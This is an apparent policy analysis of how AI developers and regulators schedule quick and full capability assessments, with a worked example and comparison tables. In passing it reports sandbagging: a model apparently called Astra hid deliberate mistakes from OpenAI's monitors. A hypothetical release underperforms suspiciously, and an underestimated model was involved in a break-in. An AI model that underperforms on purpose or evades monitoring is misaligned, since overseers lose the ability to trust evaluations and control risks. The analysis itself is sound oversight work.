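In version 2, OpenAI says it monitors new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". A firmer rule would be to rerun the automated tests on released models whenever a new method raises some model's score by, say, five percentage points. OpenAI would then do a deep dive on any released model that reached an indicative threshold in the reruns. The reruns take little effort, and one new method can make the findings on many models out of date. But the rule may miss methods that outsiders discover and keep to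 themselves. It also comes too late for a model whose weights are public, because OpenAI can't take them back.

OpenAI decides when to add tools, offer fine-tuning or release weights, so these changes are easier to notice. Under version 2 of the framework, they can already require OpenAI to rerun the automated suite, but a deep dive remains optional.

thezvi proposes a more precise version of this trigger. An evaluation can clear a model only for a particular set of conditions, so OpenAI should state the assumptions behind each finding and evaluate the model again if any of them stops being true. A Capabilities Report might assume, for example, that customers can't fine-tune the model and that it works for no more than 12 hours at a time. Offering 24-hour runs would then reopen the finding, and nobody would have to decide whether the change felt significant. The weak point is the assumptions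 that nobody thinks to write down. Customers can also connect a model to their own software without telling OpenAI.

### Triggers based on behaviour

Signs of underperformance are valuable because they can cast doubt on a low score that would otherwise attract no attention. In version 2, OpenAI says it can respond to sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or by using "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored. thezvi doubts that the bound will be conservative enough when it matters most, and thinks OpenAI should always assume that a model might be sandbagging.

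The signs are not reliable enough to be the only protection. OpenAI's monitors missed most of Astra's deliberate mistakes when Astra had instructions to hide them, so this trigger will mainly catch poorly hidden sandbagging. It will also raise some false alarms, such as when a formatting error makes easy questions look hard.

Incidents provide evidence from outside the tests. Version 2 of the framework commits OpenAI to reviewing whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. The framework makes no matching commitment to review a capability finding when a model proves more capable than its scores suggested.

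The break-in at Hugging Face was an occasion for a deep dive, since Pachocki said that OpenAI had underestimated the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided for each workload whether it could safely resume. This was a sensible way to contain the danger, but the post doesn't mention re-examining the capability tests that had led OpenAI to underestimate the model.

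A rule that lets incidents trigger deep dives would need a minimum severity. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". Whether or not that count is fair, OpenAI could not run 80 deep dives. Requiring one for every recorded incident would also give staff a reason to record fewer incidents.

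### Time and chance

A date could trigger a deep dive, and some other developers already use fixed intervals for their fuller assessments. A date needs no interpretation and can't be disputed. Fixed intervals work better for checking tests than for checking models, because a test can gradually lose its value without any single score looking odd, while a model's capabilities grow unevenly.

Random selection is the only trigger on the list that avoids verification bias. But most random deep dives would find nothing, so they would look like the easiest ones to cut. Someone outside the launch team would have to make the selection, because the team might otherwise skew it in its own favor.

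### Four invented releases

Suppose OpenAI makes four releases in nine months and gives each one two biology tests. Each test has 100 questions and an indicative threshold of 60%. The last column shows whether each release has really reached High, which nobody knows in advance.

| Release | Scores | Other evidence | Has it reached High? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New frontier model | 53% and 48% | The scores match OpenAI's forecasts | No |
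| 2. Small model trained to imitate release 1 | 51% and 46% | It is weaker than release 1 on every test | No |
| 3. Release 1 with fine-tuning and laboratory software | 53% and 48% | The tests don't use the new software | Yes |
| 4. New frontier model | 44% and 40% | OpenAI had forecast 60% and 55%, and the model fails easy questions but answers hard ones | Yes |

All eight scores are below 60%, so version 2 lets the SAG clear all four releases or ask for a deep dive on any of them.

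Now suppose that OpenAI uses fixed rules instead. It must run a deep dive if any of these is true:

- The top of the confidence interval for either score reaches 60%.
- Either score is more than 10 points above its forecast.
- The release gives an existing model new tools or lets customers fine-tune it.
- Twelve months have passed since the last deep dive.
- None of the other rules applies, but the release comes up in a draw with a one-in-four chance.

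The next table compares the results under three assumptions: a deep dive always gives the right answer, the last one took place just before release 1, and safeguards for one release don't protect another.

| Approach | Releases examined | Dangerous releases found, on average | Deep dives, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAG that acts only when a score reaches its mark | None | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| SAG that follows up every serious doubt | 1, 3 and 4 | 2 of 2 | 3 |
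| Fixed rules | 1, 2 and 3, and sometimes 4 | 1.25 of 2 | 3.25 |
| Fixed rules, with a careful SAG free to add more | All four | 2 of 2 | 4 |

The careful SAG does best, because it finds both dangerous releases with fewer deep dives than the rules require. The other SAG finds neither. Both SAGs follow version 2, so the outcome depends on the people in the group and how much pressure they are under.

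The rules waste a deep dive on release 2, which is a weaker copy of release 1. A biologist who had just examined release 1 would see little point in studying it, but its score of 51% is close enough to the mark to require a deep dive. The rules also miss release 4 three times out of four, because none of them covers a suspiciously low score. OpenAI could add such a rule, and presumably would after a miss like this, but the rules could still miss the next problem that nobody had thought of.

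In the last row, the SAG can add deep dives but can't cancel those the rules require. This arrangement does no worse than the rules alone if the SAG is careless, and it finds everything if the SAG is careful. It still wastes a deep dive on release 2. OpenAI could exempt small copies of models that experts have just examined, but with each exemption it could misclassify a release. Much can depend on classification, as it did with whether OpenAI called GPT-4.1 a "frontier" model.

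### The case for judgment

The best argument for discretion is that experts are scarce. Few people understand both dangerous biology and how to get good work out of an AI model, and a deep dive on a harmless copy of an earlier model keeps them from studying one whose risks are less certain. In August 2026, OpenAI needed its security experts to concentrate on Astra, and a rule that sent half of them to check a minor update would have made the company less safe.

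Tests also go out of date faster than policies. If OpenAI had based a rule on the tacit knowledge test in April 2025, almost every strong model would now trigger it, and staff would have to do pointless studies or get used to ignoring the rule. A committee can disregard a test that no longer works.

People can also game a rule once they know its threshold. If a deep dive is required only when a score has risen 10 points since the last release, three updates that each add 9 points will raise the score by 27 points without one. OpenAI could close this loophole by measuring each rise from the last model that had a deep dive, but a determined team would find another, such as choosing which questions to include. A committee that sees the whole pattern can ask the team to explain it.

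All of this assumes that the SAG is free to ask awkward questions and has time to wait for answers. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group and can decide without it. Version 2 says the SAG will strive to keep the further actions it recommends "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That is reasonable advice for choosing safeguards, but it weighs against recommending a months-long study just before a launch, which would be very disruptive.

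### What the critics want

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, use affordance theory, which studies what objects make easy or hard for people to do, to examine how strongly version 2 pushes people to act. They sort the framework's provisions on a scale from "allow" through "encourage" and "request" to "demand". They conclude that OpenAI requests tests for a few risks but demands none, and that it doesn't guarantee the resources, independence or time that testing needs. The strongest kind of provision appears only once in their tables, where it prevents the SAG from blocking a decision by the company's leadership.

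They less convincingly classify the passage on "periodic deeper dives" as a request for faster evaluations. That fits the first half of the sentence, which is about automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, but the deeper dives are meant to check those tests and are bound to be slower.

Coggins and colleagues also set a standard that no voluntary policy could easily meet. Version 2 says that every covered model undergoes the scalable evaluations before deployment, which is about as firm as a company's own policy can be, but they count this as a request because the chief executive could bypass it. By that standard, a fixed trigger for deep dives would also be a request, and OpenAI would have to reduce the chief executive's power before any rule could count as a guarantee.

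The framework requires scalable evaluations but leaves deep dives optional. If OpenAI skipped the scalable evaluations for a covered model, it would break its own policy, and an employee could report the violation through the company's procedure for raising concerns. It would be hard to say which commitment OpenAI had broken if the SAG never ordered another deep dive, because only the word "periodic" in the introduction suggests that deep dives must continue.

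thezvi calls version 2 a "trust us" document and points to the conditions on outside testing. OpenAI can decide that a deployment doesn't warrant it or that it isn't feasible. It can also invite outsiders, give them very little time and disregard what they find. thezvi would like the Preparedness team, the SAG, the leadership and the board each to have a veto over releases and training. A veto would make the SAG's doubts much harder to ignore, since OpenAI could not release the model until it had satisfied the group. It would not help if the SAG had no doubts because the scores looked fine.

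Firmer wording may not achieve much by itself. In the 2023 beta, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. According to the AI Lab Watch commentary, OpenAI ignored that promise, and the new wording is weaker but more honest. If that is right, a fixed rule on outside scrutiny has already failed to produce any. A trigger therefore needs a way for people outside the launch team to see whether OpenAI acted on it.

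### Rules that allow exceptions

OpenAI already uses firmer triggers where it thinks delay is dangerous. Under the monitoring system it described in August 2026, an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. It requires this monitoring during reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

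Deep dives could work in the same way. When a trigger appears, the SAG would have, say, two weeks to write down why a deep dive is unnecessary. If it gave no adequate reason, the deep dive would begin, and OpenAI would treat the model as High until it had the result. For release 2 in the example, one sentence about the recent study of release 1 would be enough. For release 3, the SAG would have to explain why laboratory software doesn't affect how much a model can help in a laboratory, which would be hard to defend.

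This would require only modest changes to version 2. OpenAI already promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI would have to add the list of triggers and publish each decision to skip a deep dive, redacted where necessary. Outsiders could then judge whether the SAG considers each case carefully or skips deep dives by default.

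Only some of the triggers on the list should make a deep dive mandatory. New tools, fine-tuning and released weights are the strongest candidates, because they are unmistakable and OpenAI knows about them before the launch. Scores near a cutoff should also qualify, since a deep dive is most likely to change the finding there. A yearly check of each test and an occasional random deep dive would cover some of what the SAG can't see in a Capabilities Report. Disagreements between tests, strange transcripts and minor incidents need interpretation, so the SAG should keep its discretion over those.

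OpenAI has been moving towards fixed requirements in other parts of its safety work, with its stage reviews, its plans for safety cases and its proposed industry-wide limits on capability. InfoCom notes that OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce those limits. None of these measures would require OpenAI to check whether its automated tests for biology or cybersecurity still work.

OpenAI could also give some of the discretion to people who have no stake in the release. The embedded assessors can start looking without waiting for a low score or an incident. If OpenAI extended their work to the Tracked Categories, an assessor could read the Capabilities Reports as they came in and order a deep dive when something looked wrong. The assessor might catch release 4, which the rules would probably miss, even when the SAG was under pressure to let it through.

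## How do other developers and the law schedule quick and full assessments?

Other developers also combine quick checks with fuller assessments, and some state more precisely than OpenAI what triggers a fuller one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have the most detailed schedules.

A full assessment at these companies is a complete round of testing and analysis against every relevant threshold, which differs somewhat from a deep dive at OpenAI. It would include automated tests like OpenAI's scalable evaluations and may involve outside experts, but it need not include anything as slow as a laboratory study. The policies can still be compared on what requires a company to examine a model thoroughly and how long it can wait before doing so.

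### Anthropic's compute and calendar triggers

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and committed to testing its models every three months. A year later, it reviewed its compliance and found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. Anthropic says the extra days let its teams improve their elicitation (Anthropic, 2026). The review also found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic decided that the three-month interval led to rushed work and extended it to six months.

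The new interval came with version 2.0 in October 2024 and remained until February 2026. The last text to use it, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), is version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025. Under that version, Anthropic first made a preliminary assessment to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met that description if either of these was true:

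- Its effective compute, measured by automated tests in risky subjects, had grown at least fourfold.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation had accumulated.

If neither was true, the model needed no further testing. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could still order a full assessment, but version 2.2 had no provision for skipping one that a trigger required.

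Anthropic defined effective compute by performance. A fourfold increase meant that a model did as well on the relevant tasks as a pretrained model would with four times the baseline's training compute. Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic had no similar measure for gains from later training, better prompts or better tools, so it used calendar time for those.

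Which trigger would come first depends on how fast effective compute grows. An example in Anthropic's current policy has training compute and algorithmic efficiency each tripling in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, the number of months it takes to grow by a factor of *K* is

12 × ln *K* / ln 9

For *K* = 4, this is about 7.6 months, so at a steady ninefold annual rate Anthropic's six-month limit would always have come before its compute trigger. The compute trigger mattered for sudden jumps, such as a training run many times larger than the last. The twofold trigger in OpenAI's 2023 beta would come after 3.8 months.

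The comprehensive assessment that followed had four parts. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had identified the most important ways someone could misuse the model, and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with realistic resources couldn't draw those skills out of versions of the model without safety training. Finally, it had to forecast informally how much the results would improve before the next round. Anthropic aimed to finish the assessment and make the decision within about a month.

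If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework places the burden of proof differently, because the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can clear a model on low automated scores. When a model was only just below the threshold, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger protections were ready. This was a sensible way to shorten the interval between assessments.

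### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote its policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The latest known version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, in force since 8 July. Another revision may follow. Anthropic says in a stock-market filing that it is considering an update to preserve human control over frontier model development, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

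Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers what Anthropic's models can do, how well its safeguards work, how much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify that risk. It includes every publicly available model and any internal model whose risks significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. The policy has no preliminary assessment and no compute threshold that triggers an assessment.

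A likely reason for the change is that the tests no longer gave clear answers, so running them more often was of little use. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

Each Anthropic report has a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. The company introduced this in July so that staff wouldn't have to add very recent developments at short notice. Staff can analyse a fixed situation, but the report is already somewhat out of date when it appears.

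Risk Reports don't accompany new models, so Anthropic has a separate rule for significant models that arrive between them. It publishes an analysis of a single model in two cases:

- It publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

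These analyses are the closest thing version 3.4 has to a quick tier. They differ from OpenAI's scalable evaluations because Anthropic has to judge a model's capability or risk before it knows whether the duty applies. In practice, Anthropic tests models before release and reports the results in system cards, but version 3.4 does not specify a standard set of tests for every release.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rival models pose the same risks, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

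Outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and also has significant redactions. The Trust can ask for a review at other times. Anthropic also commits to having an outside party check, about once a year, whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. This check should catch failures such as a missed deadline. As thezvi pointed out, OpenAI's embedded assessors are not assigned a check like this.

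### Google DeepMind's assessments and alert thresholds

Google DeepMind first set fixed intervals for testing its models and later dropped them. In version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In version 2.0, from February 2025, it promised only to test its most powerful models "regularly". Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, is the latest on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page and has no fixed interval for testing a model.

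Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties assessments to events in a model's life cycle. The quick check, called a material capability change assessment, typically takes place when a post-training run ends. Staff look at the model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run lightweight versions of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. They use this information to decide whether the new version differs enough from the last fully assessed one to need a full assessment.

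Google DeepMind's full tier is a critical capability assessment. A new frontier model must have one before its first release outside Google, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another only if Google DeepMind decides both that it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and that the change could materially undermine the reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

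Google DeepMind looks for a rise in capability after each post-training run, so it has some chance of noticing one that nobody expected. This partly avoids the circularity in OpenAI's rule for updates. The chance is smaller if staff rely on general benchmarks, because a model could become much better at troubleshooting virology experiments with little change in its mathematics or coding scores.

Google DeepMind's full assessment includes "early warning evaluations", which measure how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level, the company's equivalent of OpenAI's thresholds. For each level, Google DeepMind sets a lower alert threshold, meant to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. This warning should therefore come earlier than one from OpenAI's indicative thresholds, which signal that a model may have crossed a capability threshold.

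How much earlier depends on the distance between the two levels. Google DeepMind writes in its glossary that it sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than critical levels. Suppose that an ability doubles every four months and that the alert threshold is at 90% of the critical level. The warning would come

4 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.6 months

before the model reached the critical level, or less than three weeks. To give six months' warning, the alert threshold would have to be at 2^(−6/4), or about 35% of the critical level, which is not marginal. Abilities are rarely measurable on such a neat scale, but the problem is general. The right buffer depends on the time until the next assessment, and version 3.1 doesn't set a maximum. Google DeepMind may test more often, or adjust its alert thresholds, if progress is fast enough to make the buffer inadequate.

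When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts "as needed", and draws up a response plan. If the company concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy, but it also lets the company change a threshold after a model has reached it.

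Timing matters most for models that speed up AI research, because they can pose risks before anyone outside the company uses them. Google DeepMind requires safeguards for some high-risk internal uses once a model has reached the relevant level, but its only firm deadline for checking whether a model has reached that level is the first external release. It also promises "periodic" assessments of the risk from models that have shown enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control. These assessments cover internal use, but Google DeepMind doesn't say how often they will happen.

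Google DeepMind assigns decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a Substack commentary, calls the new governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. This weakness matters more when assessments are scheduled by judgment than by date, because outsiders can check a date without knowing who made the decision.

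### Microsoft's leading indicators

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025, is separate from OpenAI's legal document of the same name. Its first stage is a "leading indicator assessment", which uses benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering. Microsoft runs this assessment during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment, and repeats it at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

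A model that shows frontier-level ability then goes through a deeper capability assessment. This determines whether the model has any of the dangerous capabilities Microsoft tracks, and it rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to deploy the model.

Microsoft's schedule comes closest to OpenAI's structure. However, Microsoft requires the second stage for any model that scores high enough in the first, while OpenAI's SAG can decide against a deep dive even when a score is above the threshold. Microsoft also repeats its quick stage every six months, so a model can be rechecked even when no new release is planned. Because the second stage still depends entirely on the first, Microsoft's benchmarks could repeatedly miss a model that has a dangerous specialty but unremarkable general scores.

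### The EU's two levels of assessment

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, severe risks that could spread widely through society. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed. Its safety and security chapter has a light and a full level of assessment.

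Companies run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. These evaluations don't have to meet the code's full standards of rigour. Each company chooses its own trigger points, which may depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, or the users and tools the model can reach. It must describe and justify them in a safety framework it gives to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework partly serves this purpose.

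In a full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether the overall risk is acceptable and, if it is not, adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It must finish the assessment before it puts the model on the European market. The code also calls for independent outsiders to evaluate the model as part of the assessment, except when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

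The company must reassess the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. Further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer or a serious incident could all provide such grounds. If the company makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model to customers. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. Exceptions include models that haven't changed and models it will replace with a more capable one within a month.

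Companies have to describe in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would fail. thezvi's proposal that OpenAI state the assumptions behind each finding would work similarly.

The code therefore requires assessments at release and for important changes, and it sets a calendar limit. Its weak point is still that the company judges whether a change is important. But the AI Office receives the company's reasoning and can challenge it, which nobody outside OpenAI can do when the SAG decides against a deep dive.

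### California's rules on timing

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, mostly sets deadlines for what companies must disclose and specifies little about when they must test their models. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Such a developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, and must review it at least once a year. Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a report. The report includes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

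A separate rule covers models used inside the company. Every three months, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from internal use. It can propose another reasonable schedule. Because the duty covers "any assessment" the developer has made, a company that made none in a quarter would have nothing to summarise.

California could still have a large effect on testing, because developers must comply with the frameworks they publish and can face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework required an expert assessment of every model each year, the state could enforce that requirement. This gives companies a reason to keep firm dates out of the document they file. Anthropic covers its legal duties in California in a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI covers them in its Frontier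 Governance Framework. A court may therefore not apply a company's most specific promises about timing.

### The schedules side by side

| Policy or rule | What starts the quick check | What starts the full assessment | Longest interval between full assessments | Who decides | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Any covered deployment | A request from the SAG | No limit | Company leadership, on the SAG's advice | Scope and results of testing, with redactions |
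| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 (replaced) | New and existing models, as needed | Fourfold effective compute, six months of later improvements, or the officer's decision | Six months, plus about a month to finish | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Key materials, without sensitive details |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | A finding that a model is significantly more capable or risky than those already analysed | The calendar | Six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Reports and analyses of single models, with redactions |
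| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | The end of a post-training run | First external release, or a material increase in capability | No limit | An unnamed governance function | No general commitment to publish results |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Stages of training, deployment and a six-month limit | Frontier-level scores in the quick check | No limit | Executives responsible for AI governance | Capabilities, evaluations and risk rating |
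| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Trigger points that the company sets and justifies | Market release, or a change that undermines the risk assessment | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | The company, under the AI Office's supervision | Summaries where necessary; the AI Office gets the full report |
| California, January 2026 | No rule | No rule on testing | No limit; internal-use summaries every three months or on another agreed schedule | The company | The framework, and a report with each release |

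### What each kind of trigger misses

A compute trigger works best when models improve mainly through more computing power or better algorithms in pretraining. It can miss gains from post-training, which OpenAI's reasoning models showed could be large. Suppose a company releases a model, then spends five months improving its reasoning and tools, making it as capable as a model with six times the effective compute. If pretraining has contributed only a threefold increase, neither of Anthropic's old triggers would fire, because the compute increase is below fourfold and six months haven't passed. The combined gain would deserve a full assessment, but the rule counted the two gains separately.

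Anthropic knew about this problem and wrote that it used calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of later improvements. Unlike a compute trigger alone, the six-month limit ensured that a missed gain would eventually lead to a full assessment. The officer could order one sooner if somebody noticed the gain.

A calendar trigger doesn't depend on knowing why a model has improved, but it can come at the wrong time. Under Anthropic's current rules, a model could come out the day after a Risk Report's coverage date. That report might appear 30 days later without covering the model, and the next might take another six months, so the model could be on sale for about seven months before a Risk Report covered it. At a doubling time of four months, capability would grow by a factor of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, in that time. The rule for single models is supposed to fill this gap, but it applies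 only to models that Anthropic considers significantly more capable.

That gap occurred in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's August Risk Report had a coverage date of 15 July, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 later that month, before the report came out. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) remarks that a delay of up to a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but "now it seems like quite a while".

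Assessments on a fixed schedule also have an advantage over those triggered by a release, because they make a company reconsider models it has already released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents rather than a new model.

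A release trigger can also miss models that a company uses only internally. Model 2, in the Axios headline, is an internal Anthropic model that the company does not plan to release. Anthropic had to include it in the August report if its risks significantly exceeded those of earlier models. Google DeepMind's rules would set no deadline for the full assessment of a similar model, because the deadline depends on external release. OpenAI's version 2 does better than Google DeepMind's framework because it covers some internal agents, but it requires only the scalable evaluations.

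A developer that decides case by case when to run a full assessment can respond to things its rules didn't cover, but it may never run one. There is also little evidence when it should have run one and didn't. Anthropic could report its three-day delay in 2024 only because its policy set a deadline, and OpenAI's deep dives have no deadline.

Combining triggers covers more of these gaps than tightening any one of them. Each trigger can be fairly loose if another is likely to catch what it misses, as the EU code's six-month limit can catch a change that the company wrongly considered minor. But combining triggers adds work, and Anthropic's experience with its three-month interval suggests that too many full assessments can make each one worse. Microsoft avoids some of the extra work by running only its quick check on a fixed schedule, and OpenAI could do the same with its scalable evaluations.

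### How Anthropic's schedule worked in 2026

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second by 14 August. If we count from 24 February, when version 3.0 of its policy took effect, the six-month limit would have expired on 24 August, so the second report was on time. The second report's coverage date was 15 July, 30 days before 14 August, which is the longest gap the policy allows.

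Claude Fable 5.1 shows how the rule for single models works soon after a Risk Report. Anthropic released the model on 1 September, and the August report didn't cover it. In the system card, Anthropic assessed the model's risks in biology, automated AI research and misalignment, which cover the areas the rule lists. Anthropic was uncertain about its judgment in biology and kept the same safeguards as for Claude Fable 5. It rated the risk from automated research as low, and METR, an outside tester, agreed.

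Anthropic therefore kept to its schedule for this model. It would have done so even if it had considered Fable 5.1 significantly more capable than its predecessors, because the card contains the kind of analysis that the rule would then require. On misalignment, the card gives the same rating as the August report and cites that report for the reason. A Risk Report covering Fable 5.1 is due by 14 February 2027, five and a half months after the model's release.

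The AI news site gentic.news reported an allegation that Anthropic had broken its own policy with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Under version 3.0 of the policy, if Anthropic "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model, it had to discuss how that model affected the last Risk Report. Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6 but allegedly omitted the required discussion.

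The allegation is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview publicly but made it available through Project Glasswing, a programme for selected partners, and it is debatable whether that counts as public deployment. In April, Anthropic also published a separate risk report on whether the model might act autonomously in ways that led to serious harm. That report covers misalignment, but it doesn't by itself resolve the complaint about chemical and biological weapons.

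In May, Anthropic refined the rule for single models in version 3.3. It now compares a new model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in system cards, rather than only those in the latest Risk Report. This avoids repeated analyses of similar models, but a series of modest improvements could each fall short of "significantly more capable" because each new system card raises the baseline. The next Risk Report should capture the combined improvement, so the calendar limit makes this loophole much less serious than it would be under a purely discretionary policy.

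The rule for internal models is harder to check. thezvi cites a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, on which Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. If Anthropic had concluded that Model 2's risks significantly exceeded those of earlier models, it would have had 30 days to publish an analysis. Outsiders can see that Model 2 was in the August report, but not whether or when Anthropic reached that conclusion. In the filing that UA.News describes, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration in model development immediately. Because the 30 days begin only when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, reaching it late would delay the analysis without breaking the rule.
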